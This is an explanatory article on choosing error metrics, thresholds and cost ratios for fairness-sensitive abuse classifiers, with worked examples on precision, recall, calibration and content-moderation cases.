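# Choosing performance metrics for fairness-sensitive text classifiers: precision, recall and the cost of errors across groups

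## The two errors a text classifier makes and who bears them

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories. Social networks, online games and comment sections use classifiers to find posts that break a rule against hate speech or harassment. Users write far more than human moderators could read, so large platforms leave much of the first sorting to software. In this section, an abusive post is one that breaks the rule, and an acceptable post is any other.

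Every abuse classifier makes two kinds of error. It flags some acceptable posts, which silences the people who wrote them, and it misses some abusive posts, which leaves the people under attack unprotected. Engineers judge a classifier by a performance metric, a number that summarises how well it does on posts whose correct labels are known. Their choice of metric largely determines how many errors of each kind the finished system makes. This choice affects fairness because the errors fall unevenly across communities. Some communities write in ways that classifiers wrongly flag as abuse, others attract abuse in forms that classifiers miss, and a community can face both problems.

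### From a score to a removal

Most classifiers give each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts they rate as more likely to be abusive. Someone chooses a threshold, and when a post scores above it, the system removes the post, hides it or sends it to a human moderator.

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier, described in its guide *Moderation*, that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, including hate and harassment. In the guide's sample output, a still from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. Developers can see the scores but, as Chance and Chang (2026) point out in *Policy Over Purpose*, they cannot see the thresholds OpenAI uses to flag content. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that those policies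 may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

Other systems arrive at the score differently. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes the rule as an input, written in plain language, and its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "yes, this violates the rule". Chance and Chang use a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma and 0.7 for Perspective API, the older Google toxicity scorer that many platforms relied on. (Its operators will switch it off on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Both thresholds are choices that no rule about hate speech dictates.

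Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also removes more acceptable posts, and raising it does the reverse. Shifting the scores up or down has much the same effect, though it can be mistaken for an improvement in the classifier's understanding. Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed slurs, the ones a group has taken back for its own use, are not violations. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory uses, so the change cut wrongful flags and raised the risk of missing real attacks. To reduce both errors together, engineers need a classifier that better separates abusive posts from acceptable ones, which they can't get by changing the threshold.

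### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Suppose the members of a community, A, post 100,000 times a day, and 2,000 of those posts are abusive. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy; real base rates are hard to measure. A classifier checks every post, and the system removes the ones it flags. Each post then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is abusive and whether it was flagged.

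| | Abusive | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | 1,600 correct removals (true positives, TP) | 980 wrongful removals (false positives, FP) | 2,580 |
| Left up | 400 missed abuse (false negatives, FN) | 97,020 correctly left alone (true negatives, TN) | 97,420 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

"Positive" here only means that the classifier flagged the post. Four rates come straight out of the table.

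| Rate | What it measures | Formula | In A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | Share of all posts that are abusive | (TP + FN) / all posts | 2% |
| Recall | Share of abusive posts that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of acceptable posts that the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are abusive | TP / (TP + FP) | 62% |

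One minus recall is the false negative rate, the share of abusive posts that stay up: 20% in A.

The formulas differ most in the denominator. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) writes them as conditional probabilities. Recall is P(flagged | abusive) and the false positive rate is P(flagged | acceptable), so both are conditioned on what the post really is. Precision is P(abusive | flagged), which is conditioned on the classifier's decision. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of removals that are mistakes. In A, the false positive rate is 1%, but 38 in every hundred removals are mistakes, because acceptable posts outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1.

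The denominators also limit what a test set can measure. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a collection of queer slang in which every example is harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, one hate-speech classifier had a false positive rate of 7.8% on the collection and another had a rate of 31.2%. Recall is undefined there because the collection contains no abusive posts, and precision would be zero for any classifier that flagged anything.

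Calibration is a property of the scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it this way: a classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(abusive | score = s) = s.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 should turn out to be abusive. This lets an operator read a score as a risk, but it is a weak guarantee by itself. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the extreme case of a predictor that always returns the average. If 2% of the posts in A are abusive, a classifier that gave every post in A a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated there but useless for telling abusive posts from the rest.

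Calibration can also hold overall but fail within a group. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.7 and 700 of them are abusive, so the scores are calibrated overall. Of these posts, 900 are in standard English, and 657 of those (73%) are abusive. The other 100 are in a minority dialect, and only 43 of those are abusive. The overall rate hides the problem because so few of the posts are in the dialect. A threshold just under 0.7 removes all 1,000 posts, including 57% of the dialect posts and 27% of the standard English posts wrongly. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, developed a method for correcting scores group by group that now runs in hundreds of the company's models.

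All of these definitions assume that somebody knows which posts are abusive, which is doubtful for slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the communities concerned to judge 300 posts. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had only 21 annotators, but it suggests that members of a group may disagree about whether a "wrongful removal" in a test set was wrongful.

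### Authors, targets and readers

In some tasks one kind of error clearly matters more. But *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) argues that both do harm in hate speech detection, because false positives can censor a group's speech and false negatives permit abuse of targeted minorities. Since the two errors mostly affect different people, it helps to consider them separately.

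Wrongful removals harm the people whose posts are taken down. The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) collects five posts that Meta removed and later restored. One promoted a podcast in which a Greek drag queen applied a slur for gay men to themselves. The user who posted it told the Board they were "using slurs that people use against us as a form of empowerment". Another was a comment in Ecuador greeting a friend as "my cholo", a word with a history as an insult to indigenous and mestizo people. The Board does not say whether software or a human reviewer made each mistake. Removals can affect income as well as expression. In an earlier Board case, a drag performer said that the post Meta had removed helped them book performances.

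When a classifier misses abuse, the people targeted by it bear the harm. In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film clip in which two men quarrel over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising in Brazilian football, and captioned the clip with a monkey emoji. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) records that Meta's classifier rated the post as non-violating and that, after users appealed, a human reviewer also left it up. Meta removed it in July, after the Board took the case.

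Both errors affect readers. That post had more than 22,000 views, including from people who were not Black footballers. Readers also lose access to posts that are wrongly removed. The Board's five restored posts include a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed. The user complained that mainstream history often leaves out Dalit heroes. While the video was down, everyone who might have watched it missed out too.

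"Errors by group" can refer to the group of the person who wrote the post (the author group) or the group that the post mentions or attacks (the target group). The two can easily differ for a single abusive post. Counting wrongful removals by author group shows who gets silenced, and counting missed abuse by target group shows who goes unprotected.

### How one group gets both errors

Reclaimed slurs are the clearest case. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, contains both "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) uses the pair to show what happens when a classifier relies on the word. A classifier that learns to treat "queer" as a sign of abuse removes the first sentence, while one that learns to treat it as harmless lets the second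 through. Queer users bear both errors, as authors in the first case and as targets in the second, and an inconsistent classifier will make both.

Counter-speech, or posts that answer abuse, has a similar problem because people who rebut a claim often repeat it. For example, one post might assert that Jews are born greedy, while another quotes the phrase and traces it to medieval stereotypes. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on such pairs in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. A version of HateBERT flagged 24% of the replies as hateful and missed 78% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better, at 9% and 20%. The samples were small and the models are old, but the problem isn't specific to older models. When a system removes the reply but leaves the original, the person who replied loses their post, the target loses a defender, and readers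 see only the attack.

Some of a classifier's errors on dialect come from the labels it is trained on. Sabadin and colleagues review work by Sap and others, who found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. A later study by the same group found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels learns both the false positives and the false negatives.

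Sabadin and colleagues object to the obvious fix, making the system less sensitive to the dialect, because it also reduces protection for the dialect's speakers. This seems right for abuse written in the dialect. It is less clearly right for abuse that outsiders write in standard English, because a dialect-specific adjustment would not change how the system handles it.

Coded insults cause the opposite error, missed abuse. *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases*, by the advocacy group CyberWell, lists "juice" and "tiny hat" as code words for promoting hatred of Jews. A classifier that flagged every mention of juice would flag many harmless posts. Meta told the Oversight Board that its classifiers target only explicit violations of its hateful conduct rule, "to minimize the risk of wrongful takedowns and overenforcement". This means accepting more missed abuse in exchange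 for fewer wrongful removals. There is a case for that choice. When the Board searched public posts using the monkey emoji, it found people who appeared to be Black using it about themselves or as a joke, and others using it to comment on racism they had experienced. A filter that removed every post with the emoji would have caught the Brazilian post but also removed theirs.

The evidence that both errors often fall on the same people is weaker than these examples suggest. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds moderation systems, concede that the evidence for each error mostly comes from a different population, with over-flagging studied in dialects of English and under-protection in languages with little training data. Some direct evidence does exist. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitch's chat filter,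 found that the filter missed up to 94% of hateful messages in some datasets, while blocking up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

### Two communities, one classifier

A second community, B, also produces 100,000 posts a day, but only 500 of them are abusive. The platform runs the same classifier on B with the same threshold, and we assume that recall is again 80% and the false positive rate 1%.

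| Per day | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correct removals | 1,600 | 400 |
| Missed abuse | 400 | 100 |
| Wrongful removals | 980 | 995 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 62% | 29% |

Someone in B who looks at the day's removals has reason to think that B is treated worse. Of the 1,395 posts that the system removed in B, 71% broke no rule, compared with 38% in A.

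The platform has a reply. An acceptable post runs the same 1% risk of removal in either community, and an abusive one has the same 80% chance of coming down. The classifier is no harsher on B's members. They simply write less abuse, so there is less of it for the correct removals to come from, while the pool of acceptable posts that can go wrong is slightly larger. Writing b for the base rate,

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)).

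If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, precision falls whenever b falls. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) rearranges the same identity to explain why a score for predicting reoffending had different error rates for Black and White defendants, whose reoffending rates in the data were 51% and 39%.

To raise B's precision to A's 62% without losing recall, the platform would have to cut wrongful removals in B from 995 a day to 245, a false positive rate of about 0.25%. Raising the threshold for B alone would prevent some wrongful removals, but the classifier would then generally miss more than 100 abusive posts. The platform could also equalize precision by removing about 3,000 more acceptable posts in A, but that would help nobody.

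Readers might rank the communities the other way round, because about 1 in 240 of the posts still up at the end of the day is abusive in A, compared with 1 in 990 in B. The table also sorts posts by who wrote them, not by whom they target. If most of the abuse written in A is aimed at members of B, then B's members are also the targets of most of the 400 abusive posts that the classifier misses in A, but B's column leaves those posts out.

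## Putting a cost on each error and deriving a threshold

In community A, the classifier wrongly removes 980 posts a day and misses 400 abusive ones. To tell whether a higher threshold would be an improvement, the platform first has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful removal. The cost ratio, written c, is the cost of one missed abusive post divided by the cost of one wrongful removal. If c is 4, one miss is as bad as four wrongful removals. Once the platform has chosen c, it can calculate the threshold.

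### Facebook's three steps

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes a Facebook team's approach to the problem. The team first lists the costs and benefits a system may have for people in different groups. The people responsible for the product and its policies then explicitly decide which costs to prioritize and for whom. Finally, the team measures whether the running system makes the chosen trade-off.

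The method separates a value judgement from a measurement. An engineer can use data to check whether a classifier treats a miss as four times as bad as a wrongful removal, but not whether it should. This is one company's account of its own work, and its examples are hypothetical, so it is better evidence of how the team reasoned than of how well the method performed.

### Deriving the threshold

In the simplest of those examples, a doctor is deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor judges an untreated cancer to be four times as bad as unnecessary treatment, and can sort the patients by risk.

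| Chance of cancer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Cost of treating them all (1 per unnecessary treatment) | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost of treating none (4 per untreated cancer) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Treatment is the better option for the two riskier groups, so the doctor should set the threshold for treatment at a risk between 1 in 6 and 1 in 4.

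The same reasoning works for a single post. Suppose the post has probability p of being abusive, and count a wrongful removal as a cost of 1. Removing the post has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it up has an expected cost of c × p. Removal is cheaper when 1 − p < c × p, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + c).

Bakalar and colleagues get there by minimizing the total cost of all decisions at a threshold t:

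cost(t) = FP(t) + c · FN(t).

Raising t very slightly leaves up the posts just above the old threshold. If a share p of those posts are abusive, each post left up avoids 1 − p wrongful removals on average and adds p misses, which cost c × p. Raising the threshold lowers the total cost as long as 1 − p is larger than c × p. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at p = 1/(1 + c). For the doctor, that is 20%.

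The derivation assumes that posts with higher scores really are more likely to be abusive. It doesn't use the base rate, so the formula gives the same answer for A and B although abuse is four times as common in A. (Whether equal costs make equal thresholds fair is a separate argument.)

The result predates the work on fairness. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. If removing an acceptable post is worse than leaving it up by an amount w, and leaving an abusive post up is worse than removing it by an amount m, the threshold is w / (w + m) and c is m / w.

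The formula 1/(1 + c) gives a probability, but a platform sets its threshold on a score. Bakalar and colleagues call the actual probability of abuse among posts that score exactly at the threshold the implied threshold. If the classifier is calibrated, the implied threshold equals the score threshold. If only 60% of the posts scored at 0.9 are abusive, a platform that removes posts scoring 0.9 or higher has an implied threshold of 60%, even if it intended 90%.

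Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a spam filter in which a social media platform decides that a wrongful removal is ten times as costly as a missed piece of spam. Then c is 0.1, and the filter should remove a post only when the probability of spam exceeds 1/1.1, or 91%.

### Reading a threshold backwards

Plenty of systems have a threshold that nobody derived from costs. Bakalar and colleagues mention heuristics, inertia and mistakes as the usual origins. In such cases the formula can be turned round. If p is the implied threshold, the system behaves as though

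c = (1 − p) / p.

| Implied threshold | c | How the system treats the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | A miss is 4 times as bad as a wrongful removal |
| 50% | 1 | They are equally bad |
| 70% | 0.43 | A wrongful removal is 2.3 times as bad as a miss |
| 90% | 0.11 | A wrongful removal is 9 times as bad |
| 99% | 0.01 | A wrongful removal is 99 times as bad |

A rule of "only remove it if we're 90% sure" means leaving up nine abusive posts to avoid one wrongful removal. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% multiplies the weight on wrongful removals by eleven, so small changes near the top of the scale matter a great deal.

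Working backward from a threshold to the trade-off it implies can expose choices that nobody meant to make. Suppose a hospital treats women for cancer when their risk is at least 1 in 4, but men when it is at least 1 in 6. Bakalar and colleagues would infer that the hospital considers an untreated cancer 3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment for women, and 5 times as bad for men. That is fine if the doctors believe it, but if they don't, they may have been overestimating men's risk.

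Outsiders can't do the same for a large platform from its published figures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is an average over everything removed, including posts far above any threshold. Posts right at the threshold will generally be less likely to break the rules than that average, so these figures don't show that c is about 0.1. The overall figure also combines very different rules, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that it mostly reflects the areas with the most enforcement. On Facebook, the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam in a quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement.

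Meta has been more open about which way it moved its thresholds. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off and added layers of review. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

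Raising a threshold lowers the implied c, so Meta was giving more weight to wrongful removals than before. Meta has not published the weight it gives them now. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta's account of its newer AI systems, mentions "specific accuracy benchmarks" that every model must meet, but gives no cost ratio.

### Two errors, two sets of people

The chemotherapy example is easier than moderation in one important respect, because the same patient risks both unnecessary treatment and an untreated cancer. A policy with a lower expected cost is therefore a better bet for her.

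Suppose that c is 4 and that 1,000 posts each have a 30% chance of being abusive. Leaving them up means 300 misses at a cost of 1,200, while removing them means 700 wrongful removals at a cost of 700. The formula therefore favours removal, which lowers the total cost by 500. But 700 authors lose acceptable posts to spare the targets of the 300 abusive ones, and most of those authors may never be targets themselves.

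In Bakalar and colleagues' spam example, a filter that removes almost nothing would serve publishers best, while a much stricter one would serve readers best. They argue that the platform has to choose whom to prioritize, and that its choice need not reflect how bad each harm objectively is. They note that umbrella makers may reasonably concentrate on keeping people dry, even though cancer is worse than getting wet.

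One might argue that a platform's choice of the cost ratio c differs from neglecting a problem it didn't cause, because the choice harms people who had no say in it. Stating the ratio explicitly at least lets them see what to object to.

### Costs that vary from post to post

Using a single c for a whole platform is a simplification, because the cost of an error varies from post to post. Elkan gives a similar example of a bank that checks card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the threshold for refusing a payment should depend on its size.

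Severity is the clearest case, since a threat does more damage than a mild insult, which raises m and lowers the threshold for removal. Meta followed this logic in its 2025 changes when it kept using automated systems to search for illegal and high-severity posts but relied more on user reports for the rest. It also kept proactively hiding bullying from teenagers, which amounts to a higher c for a younger audience.

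More views increase the harm done by an attack, but also the harm done by removing something that many people wanted to read. If an audience ten times as large makes both errors ten times as bad, the threshold w / (w + m) stays the same, though the platform has good reason to check the post sooner. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses engagement, which is closely related to views, in this way. It simulates a queue for human reviewers that ranks tweets by their hate score and by early engagement, measured within ten minutes of posting. Engagement enters as a logarithm so that a few viral tweets don't crowd out more hateful ones with smaller audiences.

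Some wrongful removals do far more harm than others. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that in autumn 2026 the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions that Meta blamed on errors in its systems. A campaign page restored after the vote is of little use to the campaign. Meta's count of false positives includes each wrongly removed item once, so it can't reflect such differences in harm.

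The harm from a removal depends on the penalty as well as the post. Losing one comment is a nuisance, but if the removal also adds a strike to an account or gets it banned, the user can lose years of photographs and contacts. A ban does more harm when the user can't reverse it, and sources conflict on whether users can. Meta said in March 2026 that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI.

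*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives a cost for each post from how much its annotators agreed. Errors on posts they agreed about get a high cost, and errors on ambiguous posts get a low one. This is convenient because the data already exist, but it could fail badly on reclaimed slurs. Members of the affected communities agreed about those only slightly more often than chance, so the method would assign almost no cost to errors on them. The paper warns that "low-cost" cases may be hard because they affect groups with few annotators, and advises checking whether low agreement is concentrated in one group before using agreement to set costs.

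### Costs that vary between groups

A group can suffer more errors without each error being more harmful. For example, *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites evidence that platforms are more likely to wrongly remove comments by trans and Black users. The total FP + c · FN already counts these extra errors. The extra errors change c only if each error does more harm as errors accumulate, for instance if the tenth slur in a week hurts more than the first or a third removal makes someone stop posting.

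*Lost in Moderation* (2025) gives reasons to expect this. It argues that systematic errors of both kinds can damage trust over time, especially among creators from marginalized groups, and that abuse left online makes people feel less safe. But the two effects change c in opposite directions, because repeated abuse raises the cost of a miss and repeated removals raise the cost of a wrongful removal. For a group that often experiences both, the ratio might hardly change, even though that group has the strongest claim to a better classifier.

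Unequal access to appeals has a clearer effect. Wrongful removals do more harm to people who can't get them reversed than to people whose posts a moderator restores within the hour. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta staff complained to the *Guardian* that AI systems handle languages other than English poorly and that mistakes have become harder to fix. One employee said getting them fixed was difficult even for users who know someone at the company, so it is presumably harder for users without such contacts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations, but those are averages and could hide poor results in some languages.

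Bakalar and colleagues' framework can handle all this because it allows a separate ratio for each pairing of an author's group with a reader's group, but finding values for those ratios is much harder.

### Asking people for the ratio

One option is to ask users. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, recruited 160 people who regularly use social media and showed them decisions by a fictional platform about hateful and harmless tweets. Half of the participants rated how far they agreed with each decision on a 100-level scale. The other half used magnitude estimation, in which people pick their own numbers and give twice the number to something they feel twice as strongly about. The second method produced these average values, after rescaling:

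| | Platform removes it | Platform leaves it up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweet | +18.15 | −28.08 | 46.23 |
| Harmless tweet | −16.69 | +36.32 | 53.01 |

Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished. Users' ratings of the two errors suggest the opposite, since 28.08 / 16.69 gives a c of 1.7 and a threshold of 37%. However, a platform should compare removing a post with leaving it up, as in Elkan's general formula, which also counts users' approval of correct decisions. The differences in the last column then give a c of 0.87 and a threshold of 53%, which narrowly supports their conclusion. On the 100-level scale, the two calculations give c values of 1.2 and 1.0.

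A cautious engineer might reasonably decline to set a threshold from these numbers. Each scale had only 68 participants in the main study, and the answer reverses depending on an accounting choice that participants were not asked about. Lammerts and colleagues also studied general users and did not select people who had been attacked or had posts removed, although people with those experiences know the most about the costs.

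Another approach is to infer the cost ratio from people's choices. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), Hiranandani and colleagues proposed showing someone the results of two classifiers at a time, asking which is better, and using the answers to narrow down the threshold that person prefers. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tested this on ten people, with cancer diagnosis as the example. The ratios ran from 1.8 to 31, with six of the ten between 6 and 7. The search was coarse, so the 31 could be anything from about 20 to 63. Still, for nine of the ten people, the inferred ratio predicted more than 85% of their choices in fifteen further comparisons.

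Those ratios are about cancer and don't transfer to abuse, but the method could. A platform could show members of a targeted community the results of applying two different thresholds to a day's posts and ask which they prefer.

Averaging the answers would still be a problem. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), 43% of respondents supported removing offensive results and 41% opposed it. A ratio halfway between the two groups might suit neither. Milder measures had more support, with 54% in favour of reducing the reach of offensive results and 85% in favour of warning users about them. A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken removal, so each action needs its own ratio.

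People may care about the gap in error rates between groups as well as the number of errors. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) suggests a way to measure how much they care, using predictions of reoffending as an example. Suppose a system has false positive rates of 10% for one group and 20% for another, an average of 15%. A policy-maker states the highest false positive rate, shared by both groups, that she would accept in place of this system. If she says 17%, she would accept a rise of two percentage points in the average false positive rate to close a ten-point gap.

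### Whether the harms can share a scale

Being driven offline by threats and having a joke removed are different kinds of harm, so one can reasonably doubt that the first is "four times" as bad as the second, or that the phrase means anything. Similarly, Ali and colleagues' participants all knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

The usual reply is that any threshold already weighs the two kinds of error against each other. A platform that removes posts at 90% is treating one wrongful removal as being as bad as nine misses, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. If the platform doesn't state that ratio, it is still using it, and the ratio is harder to criticize. Setting a limit instead, such as removing no more than 1% of acceptable posts, doesn't avoid the problem, because the limit fixes a threshold and the threshold implies a ratio.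 That ratio will also change as the mix of posts changes.

This reply is right about what platforms can avoid, but it doesn't show that a common scale exists, because people often choose between things they can't measure against each other. A c of 4 is therefore best understood as a record of a decision rather than a measurement of harm, and the platform owes both authors and targets reasons for that decision. Handing the decision to human moderators doesn't remove the trade-off. Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to infer the thresholds that human reviewers apply, which may differ between groups.

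## Which error rates to compare between groups

A platform that has decided how much each error matters can still treat one group much worse than another. Whether it appears to do so often depends on which rate is compared between groups. The classifier has the same recall and false positive rate in communities A and B, but it removes 2.6% of A's posts and only 1.4% of B's, and a removal in B is less than half as likely to be correct as one in A. An auditor could truthfully report that the classifier treats the two communities equally, that it is harder on A, or that it is harder on B.

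### Removal rates

Demographic parity holds when the system removes the same share of posts from every group. It is the easiest criterion to check because it doesn't require deciding which removals were mistakes. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, recommend criteria of this kind when trustworthy labels are unavailable.

Equal removal rates work badly as a target when groups differ in how much abuse they write. To match group A's removal rate, the system would have to remove about 2,580 posts a day in group B, where only 500 are abusive, so at least 2,080 of the removals would be wrongful.

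Removing the same share of comments about every group makes little sense when people attack some groups more than others. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published 1.8 million online comments that raters had checked for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The raters judged 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. If a site removed only 8% of the comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people, it would leave up more than 70% of the toxic ones.

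A useless classifier can also achieve perfect parity between groups, for example by flagging every comment. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four commercial moderation tools with a baseline that labelled comments at random. Google's Cloud Natural Language tool scored as the fairest, close to the random baseline, but it also flagged a larger share of comments than the other three. OpenAI's tool scored worst, especially on comments about different sexual orientations. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in toxicity, since the comments came from Borkan and colleagues' collection, where comments about gay people were toxic more often than comments about straight people (28% against 23%).

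### False positive rates

If false positive rates are equal, someone who writes an acceptable post runs the same risk of having it removed whichever group they belong to. This is what people who post have most reason to care about, and Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) sets it as the goal for a filter that removes toxic comments. Google calls it "equality of opportunity", but other writers use that name for equal recall, so the formula is worth checking.

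*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares false positive rates between groups of users for a classifier that acts against policy-breaking items in an unnamed Google product. The rate was 5.3 times as high for one group as for everyone else, and 2.18 times as high for another.

Part of the gap came from the mix of items. Among acceptable items, the affected group had more that were close to the line, where some human raters thought they broke the policy. To see how this works, suppose a classifier wrongly removes 0.5% of clearly acceptable posts and 8% of borderline ones, whoever wrote them. If 20% of one group's acceptable posts are borderline, but only 5% of everyone else's, the false positive rates are 2% and 0.9%. Beutel and colleagues therefore compare items that raters scored similarly and take a weighted average of the gaps:

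gap = Σ wₐ × (group's false positive rate in band a − everyone else's in band a).

In the invented example this gap is zero. In the real product some of the gap remained.

The adjustment depends on the raters' accuracy. If they misread a dialect, they will rate harmless posts in it as borderline, and the adjusted figure will then hide the classifier's errors on those posts. Beutel and colleagues assume that their raters are unbiased and admit that this is hard to check.

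Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude anyone with a long stride, and a given stride means the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman. They wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted and 40 of the 80 men, so the false positive rates are 20% and 50%. The organisers treated everyone with the same stride alike, and the gap exists because more men are tall. To close it, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

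In moderation, equalizing false positive rates would generally mean removing posts on weaker evidence in the community that writes less abuse, which is hard to defend. But people who write acceptable posts in a community with a lot of abuse have done nothing to deserve a higher risk of removal. Long's argument also assumes that a score means the same thing in each group, which is often untrue of text classifiers, as the earlier examples of dialect and reclaimed slurs suggest. A gap in false positive rates is therefore a good reason to check the classifier for faults before changing any thresholds.

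### Recall

Equal recall across groups matters most to the people targeted by abuse. When posts are grouped by whom they attack, equal recall means that an abusive post is equally likely to be removed whichever group it targets. Grouping posts by author instead shows whether the platform enforces its rule evenly against abusers, which gives victims little information about how well they are protected.

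Equal recall can leave groups facing very unequal amounts of abuse. If one group receives four times as many abusive posts as another, four times as many will stay up. Equal recall can also hide a difference in severity, for example if the missed posts are mostly threats for one group and mostly mild insults for another.

Recall is also hard to measure, because someone has to find the abuse that the system missed. Beutel and colleagues had too little data to measure false negatives well. As far as they could tell, the groups with more false positives had fewer false negatives, as one would expect if the classifier simply scored those groups' items higher.

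*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) combines equal recall with equal false positive rates in a criterion called equalized odds:

P(flagged | group A, y) = P(flagged | group B, y), for y = abusive and y = acceptable.

A perfect classifier always satisfies it, but does not always satisfy demographic parity. The classifier used on communities A and B also satisfies it, despite being far from perfect.

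### Precision and calibration

Equal precision, or predictive parity, means that a removed post is equally likely to have deserved removal in every group. This matters when people treat a removal as evidence against its author, such as by adding a strike to the account.

Precision depends on the base rate, as A and B showed, and also on how blatant the abuse is. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to both precision and the false positive rate because they average over posts far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the system applies the same standard to everyone. Precision also changes with the test set. The classifier that has 62% precision in A would have 99% on a test set where half the posts are abusive. Real platforms are closer to A. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that harmful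 content makes up no more than 3% of tweets.

Moderators, engineers who set thresholds and anyone else who reads the scores need them to be calibrated within each group. Long considers this calibration necessary for a fair procedure once the thresholds are right. Leaving group membership out of a model doesn't guarantee it. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS reoffending score of 7 out of 10 went on to reoffend, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score.

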